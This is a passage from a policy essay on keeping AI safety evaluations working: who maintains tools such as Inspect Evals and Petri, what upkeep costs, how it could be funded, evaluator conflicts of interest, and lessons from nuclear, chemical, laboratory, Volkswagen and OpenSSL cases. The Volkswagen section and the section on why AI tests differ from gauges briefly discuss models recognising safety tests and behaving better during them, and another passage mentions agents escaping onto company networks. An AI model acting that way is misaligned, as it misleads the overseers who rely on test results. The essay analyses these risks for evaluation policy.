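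An outside steward can keep a tool going when a developer reorganises its staff. If Anthropic dissolved the team that created Petri, Meridian Labs could go on maintaining it, and researchers elsewhere would still know how to use it. But a steward loses staff too, and is also vulnerable if only two of its engineers understand the tool. It also can't easily take over tests that a developer has to keep secret, such as detailed questions about biological weapons. Evaluators inside the company are better placed to maintain those tests, provided they ask the builders about them before the builders leave.

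A legally required role preserves responsibility for the work when staff leave. For instance, the EU code's rules on roles and resources make it harder for a signatory to break up a team and leave nobody in charge of its tests. But a legal duty to fill a post doesn't guarantee that the person in it understands the tools, and the vacancy at the AI Office shows how long an important post can go without a permanent holder.

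A law could also require developers to check that the knowledge has been passed on. Once a year, someone who didn't build the test would run it from the notes alone, on a model whose score is already known, and try to get the same result. An official could verify the result without knowing anything about hacking. The exercise would expose missing settings and broken software, but a newcomer could still reproduce the score without knowing what danger the test was supposed to reveal.

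## What upkeep costs and who pays for it

Having a newcomer rerun a test once a year would take a few days of an engineer's time and a little computing. The expense would be negligible for a company that trains leading AI models. Upkeep costs more when a test needs new tasks, new human comparison data or outside reviewers. It is hardest to fund when many organisations share a tool.

### The parts of the bill

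The ARC Prize Foundation is a four-person nonprofit whose benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have used. It advertises jobs for experienced staff at $150,000 to $250,000 a year, according to Y Combinator's *ARC Prize Foundation*. The midpoint works out to about $100 an hour, a rough price for other skilled work on evaluations. Leading developers pay their own engineers far more.

Computing costs depend heavily on the test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks, or about $4,400 per model for one run of each benchmark. Running each benchmark eight times to measure how reliably the models perform would bring the total to about $320,000. A single run of PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce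 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

Researchers can cut the computing needed for simple question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For tests that use agents, the best reduction they have managed is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Most tests of hacking or autonomy use agents, so evaluators can't expect large savings on them.

Models use a lot of computing on hard tasks they fail to solve. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Running it on nine models cost $125,606, and 61.8% of that was spent on failed runs. The 125 tasks that at most one model could solve accounted for 52.3% of the total cost. Those tasks will keep the test informative as models improve, so dropping them to save money would make the test saturate sooner.

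*EarlyEval* (2026) proposes predicting an agent's result partway through a task and stopping the run early. This could save much of the money spent on failed runs, but it is risky in a safety evaluation, where the tester may need to see a rare success that comes late in a long run.

Repairs also add to computing costs. At the leaderboard's average cost, rerunning the 14 models that METR re-estimated in January 2026 once on each benchmark would cost about $62,000.

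Evaluators rarely publish what they pay experts to write tasks. METR's January revision added a net 17 long tasks. If each took an expert a 40-hour week to write and check, at $100 an hour, the 17 would cost $68,000.

Human comparison data can cost more than the computing. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering, has seven tasks with a limit of eight hours each, and METR collected 71 attempts by human experts. That is up to 568 hours of work, or about $57,000 at the same rate. Hugging Face estimates that the computing hardware for one model's pass through the tasks costs only $140 to $840. METR can reuse the human data for later models until the tasks are saturated, but then it needs longer tasks and new human data. If tasks lengthened as fast as time horizons were growing in January 2026, each expert attempt would take about seven times as long after a year. The cost of long attempts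 may be one reason METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

The budget of AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, gives some idea of what outside review costs. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. The target works out at about $460,000 per person per year. AVERI studies how audits should work and doesn't carry them out, so an auditing firm's costs could be quite different.

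These prices allow a rough yearly budget for one large developer. The quantities are invented.

| Part of upkeep | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 10 engineers at $200,000 | $2.0 million |
| Computing | 20 model versions, eight runs of nine benchmarks each | $0.7 million |
| Task writing | 50 new tasks, one expert week each | $0.2 million |
| Human comparison data | Three 16-hour attempts at each new task | $0.2 million |
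| Outside review | 6 reviewers at AVERI's cost per person | $2.8 million |

The total is $5.9 million, or 0.12% of revenue for a developer earning $5 billion a year. If the developer paid its engineers $1 million each, the total would be about $14 million, still under 0.3% of revenue. Staff and reviewers account for about four-fifths of the $5.9 million, so a law that guaranteed evaluators enough computing but not enough people would leave most of the cost uncovered.

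### The finances of Inspect Evals

A shared tool with a much smaller budget can still run short of money. In September 2025, the Inspect Evals collection held more than 90 evaluations. UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND used it. CAISI had based its version of the hacking test Cybench on the Inspect Evals version.

Arcadia Impact maintained Inspect Evals under a contract with UK AISI. That autumn it applied for money on Manifund, a site for charitable grants, and the figures here come from that application. It had asked UK AISI to raise its capacity from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0. Instead, capacity fell to 1.2 because UK AISI had budget constraints and the contract now had to cover 20% value-added tax. Arcadia Impact expected £53,000 for the three months from September to November.

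The maintainers aimed to respond to bug reports and proposed code changes within three days. To meet their targets more than 80% of the time, they needed at least 68 hours of engineering work, but they were on course to have fewer than 45. The application gives no period for these hours, but they are probably weekly, because the four engineers listed below the technical lead would together work 49 to 73 hours a week.

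Users were already doing some of the missing work. The maintainers had gathered feedback from researchers and engineers, including eight staff at UK AISI and CAISI. Some users didn't trust the tests enough to run them unchecked, so several teams could end up checking the same test. Many of the tests had begun as research code, and their authors had little reason to prepare them for uses as serious as testing a model before release.

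Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 in bridge funding. This would raise its three-month budget to £90,000, enough for about three full-time staff. Without the money, it would have to cut its managers' or engineers' hours, and cutting the engineers' hours would stop most bug fixes and code reviews.

Donors provided the full $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 and wrote that a large funder should provide "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars". Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over in the long term.

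The project's future remained uncertain after the grant. Jay Bailey, the technical lead, later wrote on a forum that a restructuring was under way and that he wasn't sure about hiring. In May 2026 the maintainers stopped adding new tests to the package, though they still welcomed outside fixes to existing ones, according to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*.

By late September that had changed too. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) names a new maintainer, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks. The nonprofit accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance. Others can report faults and upload the logs, but can't submit fixes. The November release of Inspect Evals has the same rule.

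In these releases, the maintainers didn't explain the rule or say who pays Generality Labs. A plausible reason for the rule is that reviewing strangers' code takes a lot of time. In 2025 Arcadia Impact said that reviews accounted for much of its growing workload. But the rule also means losing free labour and perhaps future staff, since the project's main senior engineer started as a volunteer.

### Many users, few funders

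Inspect Evals is close to what economists call a public good. One evaluator can use it without leaving less for the others, and because the code is free, nobody can exclude a user who doesn't pay. Suppose *n* organisations each save *v* a year by using such a tool, and maintaining it costs *C*. The work is worthwhile for the group when

$$nv > C$$

but an organisation gains by paying for all of it alone only when *v* > *C*.

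At £90,000 for three months, maintaining Inspect Evals would cost £360,000 a year, or about $490,000 at the exchange rate implied by the application. If it has ten users, maintaining it is worthwhile if each saves just over $49,000 a year. But no user would pay the whole bill out of self-interest unless its own savings reached $490,000. A user whose savings fall between those amounts has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

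The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did pay, but it based the amount on its own budget, while CAISI, METR and RAND depended on the result. Its £53,000 contract is equivalent to £212,000 a year, about 0.3% of the £66 million in annual funding it now reports.

The full $490,000 would be about 0.01% of revenue for a developer that brings in $5 billion, and just under 0.1% for one that brings in $500 million. The £37,000 that Arcadia Impact lacked was 41% of what it needed for the three months.

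Test results can also be shared. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run the same benchmark on the same model, because earlier users published only a final score. Abbas and colleagues want a shared database of trusted logs to reduce this waste. A coalition of researchers has created Every Eval Ever, a common format for publishing test results. However, an auditor who suspects a developer's test is broken still has to run some of it independently.

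A developer can't share its private hacking tasks without risking contamination, so it has to pay for their upkeep itself.

### What a legal duty would cost

A legal duty could make developers spend more on their own tests without providing any money for shared ones. It could even make matters worse for a project like Inspect Evals, because more companies would need working tests and send in more bug reports while the number of engineers stayed the same.

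Published estimates of compliance costs cover little of the cost of upkeep. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* puts the first year of compliance with the RAISE Act at 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or $107,000 to $281,000 at $100 an hour. The estimate came from asking language models to read the law, and New York has since replaced the text. The act also doesn't require upkeep, so the estimate leaves out most of the costs in the budget above.

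European estimates of compliance costs vary widely. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) cites figures of up to two and a half days and €7,500 for assessing one AI system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites costs as high as €400,000 for some types of system, and another estimate of up to 17% of a system's total cost. These figures concern AI systems in general. There's no good reason to expect compliance costs to grow in proportion to training costs, so the 17% estimate may not hold for a model that cost $100 million to train, where it would mean $17 million of compliance work.

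Cost forecasts for other rules can also mislead because they assume that most of the work comes at the start. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes an official estimate that put the cost of risk assessments for personal data processing in later years at 15–30% of the first year's cost. The cost of safety evaluations is unlikely to fall that much, because developers would have to keep replacing tasks and human comparison data, and the new tasks would probably be longer.

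*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs, because only organisations with large resources can train the models in question. The argument is convincing for the largest developers, but the $5.9 million budget would equal nearly 12% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 million.

Revenue thresholds exempt smaller companies from some duties. New York uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California for its main duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Under the New York law, a smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold still has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, but not a safety framework or risk assessments. The Great American AI Act draft would exempt some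 start-ups even from lighter duties, because it also sets a revenue threshold for ordinary "frontier developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The EU's presumption of systemic risk depends on computing alone, so a start-up with little revenue could face much the same duties as a very large company. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that thresholds based on computing costs could catch harmless systems and overlook smaller models with real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

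A legislature that paid for shared tests could set a lower threshold without asking each small developer to build its own collection.

### Paying for shared tools

A legislature could fund evaluation tools through a levy like New York's, though that one isn't meant for them. From 1 January 2027, large developers must pay shares of the cost of administering the state's RAISE Act, including its new oversight office. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying. If five developers split the yearly cost of Inspect Evals evenly, each would pay just under $100,000.

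A levy addresses free riding, since no covered company can leave the bill to the others. It also weakens developers' influence over the steward, because they can't withhold money when they dislike a test. The public body that distributes the money would still need to know which tools deserve it. Evaluators in other countries would benefit without contributing, although at this price that is a minor problem.

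Governments can also pay for shared tools through contracts, as UK AISI did. A government that tests models itself has a direct interest in whether the tools work. But Arcadia Impact's capacity fell by a fifth under its new contract, while demand was growing. A multi-year contract that set a minimum number of engineers would have made planning easier.

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, observes that government testing teams are small and need results they can compare between models and companies. It also wants each round of testing to build on the last. It warns that without this, testing requirements produce "the appearance of safety".

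Philanthropy can respond faster. The Manifund grant kept Inspect Evals going when its contract fell short, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had earlier paid to coordinate its volunteers. But bridge funding is temporary, and it is hard to persuade donors to fund routine repairs. AVERI raised 150 times as much to make the case for auditing and develop standards for it as Inspect Evals received to maintain tests that auditors might use. The two organisations have different aims, so this difference doesn't prove that donors neglect upkeep.

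A steward could also charge fees while keeping its code free. High-profile users sometimes asked Arcadia Impact to help them within about 24 hours, and they might pay for a guaranteed response. Charging for the tests themselves would be a mistake, because fewer outsiders could check them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the rising price of running benchmarks already burdens small academic groups. Even service fees could lead a steward to repair the tests its best customers use and leave an unpopular biology test broken.

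### When developers pay their evaluators

Developers create a conflict of interest when they pay the people who judge their models. Anthropic's draft bill would ban payments that depend on the result, such as a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator might still soften a report to keep the client.

Suppose an evaluator earns *f* a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for *T* more years. If criticising the developer's worn-out tests raises the chance of losing the contract by *p*, honesty costs the evaluator about

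$$pfT$$

If an evaluator is paid $1 million a year, has five years left to work for a developer, and would raise its chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points by reporting a problem, its expected loss from reporting is $1 million. The value of a good reputation or the threat of losing a licence may outweigh this loss, but both depend on someone else discovering a problem the evaluator didn't report.

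Anthropic's other idea, a common fund with an agency that assigns evaluators at random, would remove most of this pressure. Developers would still pay, but they couldn't choose a more lenient evaluator next time. The agency would have to limit developers' power to reject an assigned evaluator, or developers could keep rejecting evaluators until they got a lenient one.

Developers can also contribute access instead of cash. Kahn notes that the EU code expects them to let outside evaluators test their models for free, which saves a small evaluator much of its computing bill. The evaluator still needs money for staff, and a developer can be slow or grudging in giving access to an evaluator it finds troublesome.

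Insurers and investors may be better clients for an evaluator, because they lose money if a report understates the danger. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, has donated to AVERI. Brundage attributes the donation to the insurer's interest in checking whether companies comply with the standards it writes. But an insurer is concerned only with losses it might have to pay for, which could be far smaller than the harm a dangerous model does to the public.

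The conflict of interest in funding a shared tool is milder when the tool's code is public. If Anthropic paid Meridian Labs to maintain Petri, outsiders could still check whether someone had weakened it. They couldn't check a private collection of biology tasks, so who pays for its upkeep matters more.

Changing who pays would not remove every conflict of interest. Kahn reports that the companies subject to audits often lure away people who can do them. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it, even if a public fund pays the fee. A waiting period before evaluators could join companies they had assessed would reduce the temptation, but it would also make evaluator jobs, which are already hard to fill, less attractive.

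## How other industries keep their safety tests working

American nuclear operators also pay the organisation that judges them, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but it has still criticised them. The industry set it up in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its history, and those of chemical plants, laboratories, car makers and internet software, help show when people keep up this kind of work voluntarily and when they do so only because a law requires it.

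### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

INPO writes standards for running nuclear plants and sends teams to check whether operators meet them. According to *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, a paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, INPO took much of its approach from the nuclear navy, and its first chief executive was a retired admiral. INPO deals separately with workers, managers and senior executives, and wants every plant to find and correct its own faults.

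Much of the pressure comes from other operators. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's yearly conference in which chief executives see their plants ranked from best to worst. The executives with the lowest-ranked plants have to face peers whose business they are putting at risk, because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. Rees named his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this shared danger and based it on well over a hundred interviews.

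Rees considers INPO highly successful. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) summarises his reasons: the industry had few companies, government regulation reduced competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

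INPO's share of the improvement is hard to determine because every US operator of a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it, which leaves no non-members for comparison. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more credit to the new regulations and stricter enforcement that followed the accident, and to the protesters who had learned to diagnose individual plants' faults. Both accounts could be true, since INPO's threats depended on a regulator that could carry them out.

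Leading AI developers are also few, and one company's accident can hurt the others' reputations. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were utilities with local monopolies, so they usually kept their customers when they stopped to repair their instruments. In the earlier game with two developers, *k*, the business a company gains by skipping upkeep, would be close to zero for these utilities. An AI developer may lose customers if it spends an extra month replacing a saturated test.

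### Chemical companies without penalties

The chemical industry also tried to regulate itself, but without a regulator to enforce the rules. Its American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies.

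Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up programmes and employ specialists, but let them set their own targets. For instance, companies had to keep reducing waste, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent in the results, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check these results, and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

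King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They first weighted each chemical by its danger:

$$E_{it} = \sum_c w_c\, e_{cit}$$

Here *e* is the number of pounds of chemical *c* that facility *i* released in year *t*. The weight *w* is one divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that a company must report. This threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that amount. This kept a company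 from looking dirty just because it was large or made something that is dirty to produce.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members by this relative measure. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that comparison depends on the few companies that joined late or left early. They therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, and are more confident that it didn't make members improve faster.

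The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because a careless company is harder to pick out when it has adopted the same codes as a careful one. An AI developer could use its signature on the White House accord in the same way, although the accord at least calls for an outside auditor.

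King and Lenox acknowledged that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. They also left open whether members had improved in other ways, such as having fewer accidents. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies that covered a longer period. One supported King and Lenox's findings on pollution, with members' plants emitting about 16% more than comparable plants. But the other, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that the programme reduced accidents by more than two-thirds.

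A plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and may kill its own staff, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If so, voluntary upkeep should work better for AI tests that protect the developer, such as checks on whether an agent can escape onto the company's own network, than for tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

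The programme later became stricter. In 2002 the association told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King concludes that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. They also have a forum for writing new rules as circumstances change, and any joint programme for AI tests would need to use one almost constantly.

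### The law on gauges

Criterion XII of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, which dates from 1970, requires nuclear plant operators to maintain their measuring instruments. Nearly identical wording applies to the storage of spent fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Control of measuring and test equipment* requires gauges and other testing devices to be "properly controlled, calibrated, and adjusted at specified periods to maintain accuracy within necessary limits."

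The duty is permanent, but the rule lets the company set the instrument, period and limits for each device. An inspector can then compare the company's schedule with its records. The US Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear sites, has a checklist for such inspections, *CRAD, Measuring and Testing Equipment Assessment Plan* (2003). Assessors check that each instrument has its own identification and a traceable calibration, that a recall system tracks every instrument, and that staff have taken inaccurate ones out of service. An assessor can do much of this without knowing how the reactor works.

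When a company finds a bad gauge, NQA-1, the nuclear industry's main quality standard, also requires it to evaluate whether earlier results from that gauge are still valid. If a gauge is equally likely to fail at any time between yearly checks, staff will discover the fault six months late on average. An AI developer that rechecked its hacking tasks once a year might have released two or three models in that time, and would need to review the earlier results for each of them. None of the AI laws and bills discussed earlier expressly requires such a review for every faulty test, though the EU code's duty to reassess a model comes close.

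Laboratories that test the safety of drugs and chemicals have a comparable duty. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote its rules on good laboratory practice in the 1970s, after its inspectors found careless and even fabricated studies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance and calibration of equipment* requires laboratories to test and calibrate equipment adequately and to put their methods and schedules in writing. Management must authorise significant changes to these procedures in writing (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The rule, as published by LegalFix, also requires the procedures to name who is responsible for each operation. After a breakdown, the laboratory must record the defect, how and when it was discovered, and what staff did about it. An almost identical rule, in the eCFR's *Maintenance and calibration of equipment*, covers laboratories that test chemicals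 for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

The FDA can disqualify a laboratory that neglects calibration and refuse to consider its studies, so the laboratory can lose far more than a calibration costs. It is hard to measure how much the rules improved accuracy, because every laboratory they cover has to follow them.

The nuclear rule is under review. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a lighter set of quality criteria that some applicants could use instead of the old ones. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports concerns about how well the old criteria fit modern practice. The NRC expects the whole package of reforms, most of which don't involve instruments, to save $1.86 billion. Although the NRC was looking for requirements to remove, the lighter criteria, set out in its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*,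 would still require companies to "calibrate and maintain equipment used for activities affecting quality."

The proposal would also let each company match its effort to the importance of the equipment. In return, the company would document its whole quality system, have technically qualified people assess it independently, and get the NRC's approval before changing it. California's SB 53 has no such approval step.

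These duties still need inspectors. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is losing staff unusually fast. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

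Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years while emitting up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. The test equipment had been properly maintained and measured the exhaust correctly. But the official test ran each car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds, and Volkswagen's engineers knew the sequence. They wrote software that monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and turned the pollution controls fully on only when these matched the test.

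Outsiders discovered the problem by testing cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars fitted with portable instruments. The engineers reported in 2014 that two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while a BMW mostly met it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015 after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the affair has cost the company more than €30 billion.

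Opponents of detailed rules can cite this case, because Volkswagen learned to recognise the test that the law prescribed. But the law also banned such software, and the threat to withhold approval finally made Volkswagen confess. The regulators' mistake was to rely on one predictable procedure. Within days of announcing the violation, the EPA told carmakers that it would add new tests but declined to describe them. The European Union, which had already been working on road tests, made them compulsory for new models from September 2017.

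A model that recognises a safety test and behaves better during it poses much the same problem. Testing it in conditions that resemble ordinary use, as Anthropic's Dish add-on tries to do, is like testing the car on the road. But the cheating at Volkswagen was deliberate, so prosecutors had people to charge. A model can learn to do this in training without anyone at the developer intending it, and a ban on deliberate cheating would not prevent that.

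### OpenSSL and the unpaid maintainers

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. Like Inspect Evals, it is a shared tool that many organisations use and few pay for, though it isn't a safety test. By 2014 a large share of the world's websites depended on it, but the project had one full-time developer and usually received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some income from contract work.

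That April, researchers at Google and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon revealed a flaw known as Heartbleed. OpenSSL had a feature that let one computer check whether another was still connected. The first computer sent a short message and stated its length, and the second sent the same message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the message's actual length. An attacker could send a single character, claim it was 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys.

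The flaw had been in released versions of OpenSSL for about two years. The code was public, so anyone could have found the flaw, but nobody was responsible for looking. A volunteer had written the feature that contained it, and the one colleague who reviewed the feature missed it. Companies used OpenSSL for free and had little reason to ask how many people maintained it.

Within weeks of Heartbleed, a security flaw in OpenSSL, the Linux Foundation had set up a fund to which more than a dozen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. OpenSSL soon had money for two more full-time developers. No law required this, so the case gives some support to voluntary funding. But the companies could have prevented much of the damage for a tiny fraction of their revenue, and they waited until the flaw had exposed their own customers. Users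 of an outdated biology test might never get such a clear warning.

#### What the EU now requires

The EU has since made part of this work a legal requirement. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital parts, from baby monitors to office software. Manufacturers must test their products' security regularly and fix weaknesses throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years. They are also responsible for the free components they build in, such as OpenSSL. If they find a weakness in one, they must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix they write.

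The act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. Under the European Union's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), a steward must have a documented security policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of weaknesses. Stewards must also cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face the act's fines, which for manufacturers can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The heavier duties fall on the companies that earn money from the software, but the act doesn't make them fund its maintainers.

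Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report certain weaknesses and incidents within 24 hours, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for the rest of the act, so it is too early to know whether the upkeep of shared software will improve.

The act imposes both a 24-hour deadline and a duty to keep looking for weaknesses. Anthropic's draft AI bill has a 72-hour deadline but, in the published accounts, no such duty.

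### When upkeep lasted

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Who maintained the test or tool | Who could see neglect | What neglect cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | INPO, with the operators' money | INPO's inspectors, other chief executives and sometimes the NRC | Embarrassment and, at worst, a shutdown | Rees credits INPO with much safer plants |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company, which also assessed itself | Mostly the company itself | Very little | Members cut pollution no faster than others, but had fewer accidents |
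| Calibration rules | The plant or laboratory | Inspectors, from dated records | Rejected studies or action by the regulator | The duty has lasted for decades |
| Volkswagen | Government regulators | Nobody who relied on the official test | Over €30 billion, once outsiders had measured on the road | Regulators added less predictable tests |
| OpenSSL before Heartbleed | One full-time developer and some volunteers | Anyone who read the code, but few did | Nothing for most users until the flaw became public | Companies began to pay |

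Voluntary upkeep lasted best where outsiders looked for neglect and the company suffered soon after they found it. Nuclear operators faced both pressures, while chemical companies faced neither over their emissions, although they suffered directly from accidents. OpenSSL's code went largely unchecked even though anyone could read it. Publishing the code of a tool such as Petri likewise makes outside checks possible, but someone still needs the time and a reason to do them.

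King and Lenox also suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", and they warn that becoming informed is difficult. They could study the chemical industry only because the law made factories report their emissions every year. AI developers have no comparable duty to publish when they last rechecked their tests, so a researcher repeating the study for AI would have very little data.

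The law seems to have helped most where it required a routine that leaves records, such as calibrating a gauge on schedule. Regulators did worse when they fixed the test procedure and companies knew exactly what it was. The nuclear industry is the best example of voluntary upkeep, but its operators were already legally required to calibrate their instruments before the industry set up its voluntary body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The case therefore shows that a voluntary body can add to a legal minimum, but gives little reason to think it could replace one.

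### Why an AI test is not a gauge

A technician can calibrate a scale because a one-kilogram reference weight stays at one kilogram. Suppose the scale shows *y* = *gx* for an object of true weight *x*, where *g* should be 1. The technician puts on a reference weight *x*₀, reads *y*₀, and calculates

$$g = \frac{y_0}{x_0}$$

If a scale shows 0.95 kilograms for a one-kilogram reference weight, dividing later readings by 0.95 corrects them. Nobody has a comparable reference for measuring a model's ability to hack. When a new model scores ten points higher than the last one, it may be better at hacking, or the answers may have been in its training data.

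Developers could partly check their safety tests by keeping an old model unchanged, retesting it on a schedule and recording the results, much as a laboratory does with its scales. If the model scores 40% on a hacking test in January but 30% in June, after enough runs to rule out chance, something in the harness, the tasks or the scoring has changed. This check would catch broken software and altered settings.

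Retesting an old model would miss most of the other ways AI tests decay. The old model would still score 40% on a test that newer models had memorised, or on one where they all scored 97%. Its score also wouldn't reveal that a newer model recognises the test, because the old one may never have had that ability. Unlike a scale, an AI test can be sound for one model and useless for the next, because its accuracy can depend on what the model knows about the test.

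A laboratory can calibrate its instruments on a schedule because it knows roughly how fast they drift. But a single model release can suddenly make an AI test obsolete, so a developer that reviews its tests yearly or even quarterly could end up relying on a useless one. Developers can often tell better from a new model's scores than from the calendar when a test needs work.

Replacing a test also takes more judgement than adjusting a gauge. A technician who follows the manual will usually get the gauge right, and an inspector can confirm it with another reference weight. A developer that replaces its saturated hacking tasks has to decide what a more dangerous attacker would do, write tasks that test for it, and choose what score should cause concern. An inspector would need other experts to check those choices.
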